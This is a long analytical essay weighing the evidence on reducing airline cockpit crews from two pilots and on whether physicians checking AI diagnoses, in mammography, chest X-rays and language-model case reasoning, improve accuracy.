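ALPA's leaders kept their promise to accept the verdict. In August 1981 United's pilots, who had led the opposition, ratified a contract that allowed two-person crews on the 737 and whatever crew the FAA approved on the 767. A United union official told FAA World that the extra pilot had put them "in a very unfavorable competitive position". Congress had recently deregulated the airlines, so United's rivals could undercut it. Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* recounts that Eastern, the 757's launch customer, had agreed under union pressure to keep a third crew member, but the aircraft entered service with two.

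Accident rates fell over the following decades, while the three-person jets gradually retired. This makes it unlikely that removing the engineer did great harm, but it does not show that the change was harmless. Screen displays and flight-management computers reached airline cockpits in 1982, according to FlightGlobal, just as the new two-person jets arrived. Collision-warning systems and better teamwork training followed. These improvements could have hidden a small loss of safety from removing the third crew member. Accident rates had also been falling throughout the 1970s, when many jets still carried three.

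ALPA now defends two pilots as firmly as it once defended three. *Aviation's Safeguard*, an article by Freeze in the union's magazine, calls two well-trained and well-rested pilots an airliner's most vital safety feature. Freeze explains the earlier position by saying ALPA agreed to two only after the idea had been "rigorously tested and proven to be safe".

There is some truth in this. The DC-9-80 went through more than 1,000 hours of flight tests, and by 1981 two-person jets had made over 19 million departures. During the dispute, ALPA had also conceded that a third crew member might one day become unnecessary. But nobody ran the simulator comparison ALPA wanted, and most of those departures took place while it was still demanding a third pilot. Two things did change in 1981. A panel ruled against ALPA, which had promised to accept the result, and ALPA's largest group of pilots decided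 the third seat was hurting their employer.

The union's record is a good reason to examine its present claim carefully, especially as it again cites workload, incapacitation and the value of an extra crew member who can spot problems. But that record does not show that one pilot would be enough. After airliners dropped the flight engineer, each pilot still had a colleague who could catch a mistake or take over the controls. The Task Force was not very worried about incapacitation because a second pilot could land the aircraft, so its reasoning cannot support a cockpit with only one.

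## Does the evidence support requiring two airline pilots today?

Aircraft manufacturers now want regulators to let one pilot control an airliner, for part of the cruise or for the whole flight. Recent research addresses both ideas directly, but it provides less evidence than either side's confidence suggests.

### What would change

According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a commercial flight in the EU needs two pilots at the controls if the aircraft is a jet or has more than nine passenger seats. US airline rules also require at least two pilots. On long routes, airlines carry a third and often a fourth pilot so that two can fly while the others sleep.

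Under extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), a long flight would carry only two pilots, who would take turns sleeping during the cruise. Each would fly alone for 120 to 150 minutes at a time. Relief pilots' jobs are therefore the most directly at risk. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot aboard from take-off to landing.

Pilots already fly alone for short periods, such as when a colleague goes to the toilet. European guidance also allows "controlled rest", in which one of the two pilots naps at their station for up to 45 minutes, then has 20 minutes to recover before taking control. Extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) would roughly double the time alone, make it routine, and possibly let the resting pilot leave the cockpit.

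### What the European study concluded

EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace research centres, NLR and DLR, to find out whether eMCO could offer an equivalent level of safety. The centres reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. Zon and Roelen (2025) combined the results in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. They asked what the second pilot contributes in each event that a crew might face in cruise, such as a fuel leak, a fire or an unruly passenger, and what could replace that contribution.

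They found three main gaps. Nobody had shown that equipment could detect an incapacitated pilot as well as a colleague does, nobody had found a substitute for cross-checking, and it was unclear what a pilot who had just woken up could safely do. They concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

Zon and Roelen found that the case for equivalence had not been made, partly because the manufacturers had not told them how their systems would work. For several tasks, including the briefing that brings a woken pilot up to date, they wrote that they could not estimate how well the systems would support the crew. Pilots' unions and some news reports have presented this as a finding that flying with one pilot is unsafe, but Zon and Roelen did not estimate an accident rate for eMCO, so they could not have found that it was higher.

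The manufacturers are asking for the rule to change, and strong test results would help them. Their silence on the details is a weak reason to doubt that they had such results by 2025, since the details could be trade secrets or the designs may have been unfinished.

### Nine crews and a closed airport

In September 2024, nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes two scenarios in which the captain left the cockpit and the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone until something went wrong.

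On a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, a passenger fell ill, recovered somewhat and then had a heart attack. Four of the lone pilots called the captain back after the first or second report from the cabin. The other five waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. One of these five chose to divert to Lisbon, overlooking that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. The crew noticed the mistake only after the captain returned and they reviewed the decision together. They then changed course for Faro.

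Zon and Roelen cite this as an example of how vulnerable a pilot's decisions are when nobody else checks them. The detailed results are less clear-cut. The returning captain had also asked for a course to Lisbon before the two pilots found the error. In another crew that was already back together, the captain had also missed the notice and so initially chose Lisbon. A structured review of the options by two people seems to have caught the mistake, which the presence of a second pilot alone had not prevented. That is evidence for cross-checking, but nobody tested whether a lone pilot with software that flags closed airports would have done as well.

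In the other scenario, over the North Atlantic, one hydraulic system failed while the pilot was alone and a second failed as the captain sat down. All nine pilots worked through the emergency checklists by themselves. Their median rating for mental demand was 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 for the medical emergency, and two gave the maximum rating. One accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because this set off another warning. Several pilots said that the A350's automation made the failures manageable and that they would have been much harder to handle in an older aircraft.

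In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain, and in four of those eight the crew later picked a different one. Not every change corrected a mistake. Three crews calculated their landing distance without reverse thrust, even though it still worked. That calculation ruled out every nearby runway, so they diverted to London, about an hour further on. Niedermeier and Buch could not tell whether the crews left out reverse thrust as a precaution or by oversight.

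The experiment has two serious limits. No crew flew the same scenarios with both pilots at the controls throughout, so we cannot tell how many of these errors came from being alone. The resting captains also waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar instead of sleeping. To allow for grogginess, the procedure barred them from acting or taking part in decisions for 15 minutes after the call. Five of the nine broke this rule in the medical scenario and six in the hydraulic one. They had less reason to obey it because they were wide awake, but several pilots said that a fixed wait would not work in real operations either. A safety case that relies on a captain staying out of an emergency for 15 minutes is probably unrealistic.

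### Waking a pilot for an engine fire

Sleep inertia is the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. Earlier research found that it can last up to 35 minutes, and people are poor at judging how impaired they are. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier tested its effect on five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator (*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, 2025). The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after three or four hours of sleep. During the simulated flight, the first officer slept in the cockpit seat while the captain flew.

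Three crews had their solo segment cut short after 67 minutes, and an engine caught fire about four minutes after the first officer woke. The other two crews completed the full two-and-a-half-hour segment, and the fire started about an hour after the first officer woke.

| Average minutes from the fire warning | First officer awake for an hour (2 crews) | First officer just woken (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
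| Fire button pressed | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Warning cleared | 2.3 | 6.1 |

The urgent steps took about the same time in both groups. The large difference in the last row comes mostly from one crew that took 11 minutes, and clearing the warning is not urgent. This result favours eMCO only slightly. With two crews in one group and three in the other, even a large effect could have gone unnoticed. The sleepers whose brain activity was recorded also woke from light sleep, when grogginess tends to be milder. Fischer and colleagues measured speed, which sleep inertia generally affects less than accuracy.

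One of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act. His captain did both jobs and put out the fire, but said it took more effort. If a woken pilot can be unfit, the aircraft has to be one that a single pilot can handle in an emergency, regardless of the average results.

The pilot who stays awake may be a bigger worry than the one who sleeps. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. One captain suggested that a bored, exhausted pilot could be more of a problem in an emergency than a colleague who had just woken up. However, the early hour and the lack of caffeine may explain much of the captains' tiredness. They were not allowed coffee or food, and no crew flew the same early shift with both pilots awake for comparison.

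Fischer and colleagues planned for ten crews, each flying both versions, but recruited only five in ten months. They did not pay the pilots for their time, and they suspected that the politics of the subject also discouraged people from taking part. In a dispute like this one, volunteers may differ from other pilots in what they hope the experiment will show.

### How often is a pilot incapacitated?

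Zon and Roelen put the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation among older airline pilots at about one in a million, but do not give a unit. The figure comes from *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024), where it is the higher of two estimates for pilots aged 55 to 64. That estimate, 1.04 per million hours, is based on hospital admissions for heart and circulatory disease in the general population. The lower one, about 0.06 per million hours, is based on deaths. Both are adjusted for pilots' better health.

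If airlines operated a thousand eMCO flights a day, each with five hours of solo flying, and every pilot was in this age group, pilots would fly about 1.8 million solo hours a year. The upper estimate implies about two sudden incapacitations a year during those hours, and the lower one implies one every nine years. Most pilots are younger, so the real number would be smaller. The autopilot would normally keep flying, but the cockpit might have no working pilot for several minutes while the other pilot woke up and returned.

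Partial incapacitation is far more common and harder to measure. Roelen and colleagues received 6,645 complete responses to a survey distributed through airlines and pilots' unions. On average, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague once every 435 flight hours. They mentioned fatigue most often as the cause, followed by stomach illness.

These survey rates are probably too high. The same pilots reported taking over from a totally incapacitated colleague about once every 10,000 hours. A US study of airline medical records, which Roelen and colleagues also cite, found at most 0.45 incapacitations per million hours, a rate more than 200 times lower. The conclusion of Roelen and colleagues' paper gives this figure as 0.45 per ten million hours, which would make the gap ten times wider. Many pilots counted a colleague who had fallen asleep as incapacitated, while the US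 study counted only medical events. A few respondents also gave very high numbers, which raise the average.

The study uses 90 seconds as its benchmark for how quickly a human colleague would notice that a pilot is incapacitated. The figure comes from a 1971 simulator experiment on subtle incapacitation, in which detection took between 30 seconds and four minutes. Roelen and colleagues found no single instrument that could measure every kind of incapacitation. Cameras are less reliable when pilots wear sunglasses or the light changes, and pilots are unlikely to accept electrodes on their heads. Monitoring activity at the controls reveals little in cruise, when a healthy pilot may do nothing for long stretches. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they would often be too late, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

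Roelen and colleagues argue that a failure to detect incapacitation should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. If that is read as a limit on undetected cases, sudden collapse is already rarer than the limit, even without a detector. Subtle incapacitation is harder to keep within the limit. At the rate pilots reported in the survey, a detector would have to catch all but about one case in 230. Even if the survey overstated the rate tenfold, the detector could miss only about one in 23, and no detector in the study was backed by evidence that it performs that well.

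Having one pilot fly while the other sleeps also creates practical problems. The lone pilot cannot leave the seat during a solo segment, which can last two and a half hours, but healthy pilots need a toilet about every two hours. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, so the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the alarm and put on a mask in that time. Shorter segments would largely solve the first problem, and a better mask might solve the second.

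### What the aircraft can already do

Automation can now do some of the second pilot's emergency work. Certain Airbus aircraft can automatically descend after losing cabin pressure and follow collision-avoidance instructions. Garmin sells a system for small aircraft that picks an airport and lands there if the pilot stops responding or a passenger presses a button.

In December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, landed itself near Denver in the first real emergency use of Garmin's automatic landing system. A loss of cabin pressure had triggered the system. The two pilots were conscious, and according to the operator they chose to leave it in control. The landing shows that automatic rescue can work outside a test programme, but not how reliably, since a single success is compatible with almost any failure rate. A large airliner also needs a longer runway and has more complicated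 systems that can fail.

None of this replaces cross-checking. Zon and Roelen expect that software could check some predictable tasks, but not every decision. Automation can also remove the need for a check. Today, before one pilot shuts down an engine that is on fire, the other confirms that it is the right one, because a mistake could be disastrous. An aircraft that handled engine fires automatically would not need that confirmation, but somebody would have to show that the software never shut down the wrong engine.

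### The comparison that NASA ran

NASA and the US aviation regulator ran a simulator comparison like the one ALPA had wanted in 1981, though with smaller crews. Randall Bailey and colleagues reported it in *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations* (2017). Airline pilots flew normal flights and flights with system failures as a full crew, with one pilot resting, or alone.

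Pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload than crews of two, and rated their own safety and performance significantly lower. But every crew, including the single pilots, overcame every failure.

Both sides can cite part of this result. The pilots were using a cockpit designed for two, so equipment designed for one might reduce the extra workload. But a much more dangerous crew arrangement could also get through a handful of simulated failures. The higher workload is some evidence for keeping the second pilot, but it does not show how many accidents that pilot prevents.

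### One pilot for the whole flight

Supporters of single-pilot airliners can point to small jets such as the Cessna Citation 525, the Pilatus PC-24 and the HondaJet. Regulators have certified these jets for one pilot, provided equipment such as the autopilot is working (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*). EU rules still require two pilots when a jet carries paying passengers.

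These aircraft show that one person can fly a modern jet. They are weak evidence about airliners, because regulators knowingly accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, where an accident kills fewer people.

Between 1980 and 1989, US investigators recorded 32 cases of pilot incapacitation in charter and other on-demand flights. These led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. The records may exaggerate the contrast, since a charter pilot who felt faint and recovered might never appear in them, and none of those aircraft could land themselves. But the difference clearly comes from having another pilot to take over, and the airlines' 51 safe landings are strong evidence that a second pilot works as a backup.

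Roelen and van Droogenbroeck considered several replacements for that backup. A flight attendant trained to land the aircraft would need regular practice and would have to be on every flight, including cargo flights. A pilot on the ground could help, but having one for each aircraft would save nothing, and one shared by several aircraft might face two emergencies at once. Both ground arrangements would depend on a radio link that never fails and nobody can hijack.

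The remaining option is automation. A pilot might collapse during take-off or just before landing, when even a few seconds' delay could be fatal, so the aircraft would have to be able to complete or abandon a take-off, choose an airport and land on its own. But an airliner that could do this reliably would hardly need the remaining pilot to fly it. That pilot would be on the loop for most of the flight, mainly to make decisions in situations nobody had foreseen, and would have to make them after hours with little to do.

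### Two people in the cockpit after Germanwings

A second pilot can also endanger a flight. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings A320 waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, then locked the door and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

Within days EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times, including a qualified pilot. A flight attendant would come in when a pilot went to the toilet. Nobody had had time to test whether this would stop a pilot determined to crash the plane. In 2016 EASA relaxed the advice and let each airline decide based on its own risk assessment. Lufthansa's airlines dropped the practice in 2017, arguing that it did not improve safety and meant opening the armoured door more often and for longer.

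The German pilots' union, Vereinigung Cockpit, welcomed that decision, so pilots' unions evidently do not support every rule that puts another person in the cockpit. This rule created no jobs for pilots and implied that they needed watching. The union also argued, reasonably, that a flight attendant may not recognise a dangerous control input until it is too late. Neither side had good data, because pilot suicide in airliners is extremely rare.

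The Germanwings crash still matters for eMCO because the co-pilot needed a few minutes alone behind a locked door, and eMCO would leave one pilot alone for more than two hours at a time, several times a flight. Screening offers limited protection. Roelen and colleagues cite research suggesting that medical examiners miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems, because pilots hide them for fear of losing their licences. But a suicidal pilot can already wait for a colleague's toilet break, so longer solo periods may add less risk than their length suggests.

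### Who would gain

Pilots' unions oppose both proposals under the slogan "Safety Starts with 2". One of them, ALPA, published a white paper in 2019 titled *The Dangers of Single-Pilot Operations*. The unions' members have a lot to lose. eMCO would remove relief pilots from long flights, and single-pilot operations would halve the crew on short ones. Under current medical rules, pilots aged 60 or over, and younger ones whose certificates require a qualified co-pilot, could not fly the solo segments.

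Pilots also raise concerns beyond jobs. Those in the A320 experiment worried that first officers would learn less if they spent less time flying beside an experienced captain. That could weaken safety years later in ways a simulator session would not show.

The slogan specifies a number of pilots but no standard that a crew and its equipment must meet. The unions could say how quickly a machine would have to detect that a pilot is incapacitated, or how many planted errors it would have to catch, before one pilot could rest. Manufacturers could publish their own systems' results on those measures.

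The economic gain for airlines and manufacturers is uncertain. Zon and Roelen expected eMCO to add equipment and training costs, and to bring no economic benefit unless regulators also let pilots fly and stay on duty for longer. Without that change, two pilots could not take over many of the flights that now need three or four. Zon and Roelen found no sign that regulators planned such a change.

The change that would make eMCO profitable would also make it riskier. If a flight could legally reach its destination only because both pilots had slept on the way, waking one early might force it to land elsewhere. Pilots in the A350 study raised this concern themselves, and first officers said they would also hesitate to wake a captain for what might turn out to be nothing. Five of the nine lone pilots had waited for the last call from the cabin even in a simulator, where a diversion has no real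 consequences. The experiments therefore tested a less risky version of eMCO than the one airlines would have most reason to adopt.

*Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) records that the research's consultation group included both sides of the debate, with members from pilots' associations, the airlines' trade body IATA, and the manufacturers Airbus, Dassault and Embraer. The subject was so sensitive that EASA asked the researchers to stop promoting their website and decided against presentations at public conferences. This may have protected the researchers from some lobbying, but it also reduced outside scrutiny of small experiments that both sides later cited.

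### Where the rule stands

At the end of 2026, airliners in Europe and the United States must still have two pilots at the controls. EASA's rulemaking task on extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) requires at least the level of safety that today's crews provide, so those who want the change must show that it meets this standard.

There is good evidence for requiring a second pilot on board. Second pilots have a long record of landing safely after a colleague's collapse, and nobody has shown that a machine can do the same in an airliner. The case against eMCO is weaker because a second pilot would still be on board, cruise is the quietest part of the flight, and controlled rest already leaves one pilot in charge for up to an hour. Keeping the rule is reasonable because the known gaps are serious and passengers would bear most of the risk, but the research does not show that both pilots must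 stay awake throughout the cruise.

Researchers could get better evidence by giving enough crews the same scenarios with both pilots present, with one resting nearby and with one properly asleep, and counting the errors that nobody corrects. Airlines could also compare flight data from periods of controlled rest with data from similar stretches of cruise with both pilots on duty. Missed radio calls, altitude errors and late responses to warnings are common enough to count. Manufacturers would have to let outsiders test the new cockpits, and unions would have to encourage their members to take part.

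## Does a physician's check make machine diagnosis more accurate?

Wrong diagnoses are common enough for researchers to measure error rates, whereas airline crashes are too rare to show how much a second pilot adds. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, cites an estimate that diagnostic errors affect about 12 million adult outpatients a year in the United States. Researchers can give doctors and software the same scans and compare how many each gets right.

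That count alone does not show whether the software needs a doctor's check. In April 2026 the head of New York City's public hospitals said that AI was "better than human beings" at spotting breast cancers and could replace many radiologists if regulators allowed it, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). Even if the software is more accurate, a radiologist could still improve its results by catching cancers it misses.

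### What each comparison can show

Studies compare up to four arrangements: the doctor works alone, the AI works alone, the doctor sees the AI's answer and then decides, or a rule sends each case to either the doctor or the AI.

To learn whether a physician's check makes the machine more accurate, researchers have to compare doctors who have AI with the AI alone. The largest trials with real patients have only compared doctors who have AI with doctors who don't. A hospital can use that comparison to decide whether the software is worth buying.

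### One radiologist instead of two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial, run from Lund University, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

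Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sánchez summarises an earlier analysis of the same women, which gives the figures for detection and workload.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
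| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | |

Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening, are the best available count of what screening missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12 per cent fewer of them, 82 against 93, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent and narrowly did so, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise.

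The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of all those found at screening or in the interval afterwards. The AI group had about 74 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the remaining 60 or so would probably have been found at a later screening, so finding them early may have helped. Some may never have caused symptoms, and finding those (overdiagnosis) raises sensitivity without helping anyone. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. If the AI mainly finds cancers earlier, the women in its group should have fewer cancers at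 their next screening.

MASAI is strong evidence that most mammograms do not need a second radiologist when AI supports the first. It cannot show whether they need the first, because at least one radiologist read every image. To test that, researchers could assign low-scoring examinations to either one radiologist or none and compare the number of interval cancers.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the remaining radiologist matters. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions of a commercial program on past mammograms. The older version gave its top score to 87 per cent of the cancers that screening had found. Software that cleared every lower-scoring woman by itself would have missed the other 13 per cent. But the same version also gave its top score to 45 per cent of the interval cancers, which radiologists had missed.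 The software and the radiologists evidently miss different cancers, which is when a second opinion from either is most useful.

A top score also does not establish that a woman has cancer. The 44 per cent cut in MASAI's workload implies that about one woman in nine had a second reader, but fewer than one in a hundred had cancer, so someone still had to decide which of the women with a second reader to call back.

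Hospitals can also use AI without showing its answer to the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's risk score. If the score was high, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading, and it protects the radiologists' independence. MASAI's sorting by risk saves more labour but may affect how radiologists read. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously judge images differently when their pile contains more cancers than usual.

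### Two opinions about the same X-ray

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists sometimes saw the AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, sometimes the patient's clinical history, sometimes both and sometimes neither. The researchers scored the radiologists' assessments against the averaged opinion of five senior chest radiologists.

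The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. Their own estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to the AI's, so they were taking it into account. The AI's estimates made the radiologists more accurate when it was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was unsure, and these effects cancelled out. The clinical history, which the AI was not given, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

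Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist combines the two opinions:

log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how many times more likely its output is if the patient has the condition than if they don't. For someone who weighed everything correctly, *b* and *d* would both equal 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. When its output should have multiplied the odds of disease by ten, the radiologists multiplied them by about 1.8.

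Giving the AI too little weight would reduce its benefit but could not make it harmful. The harm came from a second mistake. Radiologists treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both were based on the same image. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, a radiologist thinks it 60 per cent likely in this patient, and the AI says 30 per cent. Since 30 per cent is well above the 10 per cent average, the radiologist may take it as support and become more confident. But the AI's estimate is a lower reading of the same image, so the radiologist's estimate should normally come down. The researchers calculated that this mistake pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5 per cent of assessments.

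The radiologists' opinions still added useful information. A formula that combined each radiologist's unaided judgement with the AI's would have outperformed 86 per cent of the radiologists, compared with 78 per cent for the AI alone. The researchers tested the formula on the same data they used to fit it, so its result is slightly overstated. Even so, the formula combined the two sources better than the radiologists did.

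The best practical arrangement was to divide the cases between the AI and radiologists. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI would decide the X-rays it was confident about and a radiologist would decide the rest, usually without seeing the AI's estimate. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case, but if it is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in about half. The split that made the fewest errors also saved about $4.90 of the $10 cost of each reading.

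This experiment probably understates what a radiologist can do in practice. None of the patients had earlier X-rays for comparison, and the researchers left out children and poor-quality images. They also considered one condition at a time, whereas a radiologist looking for pneumonia may notice a tumour. But the AI came from a 2019 paper, and the five experts who set the standard had clinical histories that the AI did not. A newer program with access to those histories might take over more of the cases.

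### Physicians and language models

The best-known study of doctors and language models is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, 50 US physicians each worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

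The physicians in Goh and colleagues' study used GPT-4 as they pleased and were not given its finished answer to approve, so the study did not quite test a physician's check. Goh and colleagues also wrote the prompts for the GPT-4-only runs with some care, while the physicians had to write their own.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), came closer to testing a physician's check. They used the same cases and scoring, with a version of GPT-4 instructed to work alongside a clinician. The physician and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 physicians scored 85 per cent when the AI went first, 82 per cent when they went first, and 75 per cent with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from either group that used it.

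On average, better design removed most of the gap between physicians and the AI, but physicians working with the AI still did not beat the AI alone. Among physicians who answered first and then saw the AI's view, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 per cent of cases and fell in 8 per cent.

The AI's diagnoses also depended partly on the physician's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's first diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the physician went first, but only 3 per cent of the time when the AI did. A physician may therefore mistake a repetition of their own opinion for confirmation of it.

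There is little other evidence on language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten suitable studies up to June 2025 but could pool only two for diagnostic accuracy. The pooled estimate was so imprecise that it was compatible with AI making doctors many times more accurate or many times less accurate. Newer comparisons often don't test physicians checking a machine's diagnosis. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested eight physicians and five AI systems, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on simulated consultations, but the physicians and the systems worked separately.

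Manufacturers tend to compare doctors who have their product with doctors who don't. In November 2026 the company Aidoc released preliminary results from more than 20,000 cases for software that drafts radiology reports. Reviewers found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4 per cent of CT reports written with the drafts and 4.4 per cent of those written without, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). If these results hold up, the software is useful, but the comparison does not measure how much the radiologists improved the drafts.

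### Who is better to begin with

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better by itself, people or AI.

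People and an AI working together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In one set of experiments, an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time helped people identify birds and spot fake hotel reviews. People were right about 81 per cent of the birds on their own and 90 per cent with the AI's help. For the reviews, they went from 55 per cent to 69 per cent, which was still below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

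Part of the shortfall may be a statistical artefact. In a small experiment, whichever of the human or the machine scores higher alone has probably been lucky, so that score is too high a benchmark for the combination. The pooled experiments were also published between 2020 and mid-2023, and many used members of the public rather than experts. Still, the pattern fits the medical results, where GPT-4 did much better than the physicians on the written cases and no way of combining the two beat it.

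*Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 clinical studies, also found that teams of clinicians and AI rarely got the full benefit of both. Clinicians gained more when they saw the AI's output along with the case than when they made a judgement first. This seems to conflict with the usual advice that reviewers should make their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, but both can be right. Seeing the answer early makes people defer to it more, which raises average accuracy if the AI is usually better than they are. It also makes them less likely to notice the AI's errors, and catching those errors is the main reason to have a check.

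### Following the machine into an error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten ratings correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that the radiologists were about 80 per cent accurate on mammograms with correct advice.

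These figures fit the break-even formula, by which a check reduces errors only if the machine's error rate is above *f*/(*c* + *f*).

| Radiologists | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong (*c*) | Wrong when the AI was right (*f*) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% |
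| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% |

The supposed AI was wrong 30 per cent of the time. If very experienced radiologists checked its ratings, the error rate would fall slightly, to 28.7 per cent. If inexperienced ones did, it would rise to about 38 per cent, so they would have made fewer errors by accepting every rating.

These break-even rates do not apply directly to a clinic. The scale has several levels, and a rating one level off may not affect the patient, so *f* probably overstates the damage. Missing a cancer is also worse than raising a false alarm. If each error that the very experienced radiologists corrected were ten times as harmful as each one they introduced, their break-even rate would fall to just under 4 per cent. Real software is wrong much less often than 30 per cent of the time, which makes a check less valuable, and radiologists who seldom see an error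 may also become less alert to one.

Errors of omission are harder to catch, because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening readers each examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it.

Experience seems to protect doctors best against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 23 per cent of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63 per cent without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable with or without the AI. Each group had only 30 readings, so the true difference could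 be much smaller.

AI's errors can still mislead doctors who have been trained to use it. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than the others. The course may still have helped, since the trial included no untrained physicians for comparison. In a different experiment, physicians did about as badly when wrong advice came from a human expert as when the same advice came from a machine.

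MASAI gives some reason to think these laboratory results exaggerate the danger. Almost nine in ten of its mammograms had only one reader, a radiologist assisted by AI. Interval cancers did not rise, though they should have if seeing no AI warning had made radiologists as careless as in the eye-tracking study and nothing had made up for it. Either the radiologists stayed more alert with real patients, or the AI pointed out more cancers than it led them to overlook.

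### Checking after the novelty wears off

Most experiments last a few hours, but a physician may check the same program for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI flagged at first, and 12 per cent by the second year.

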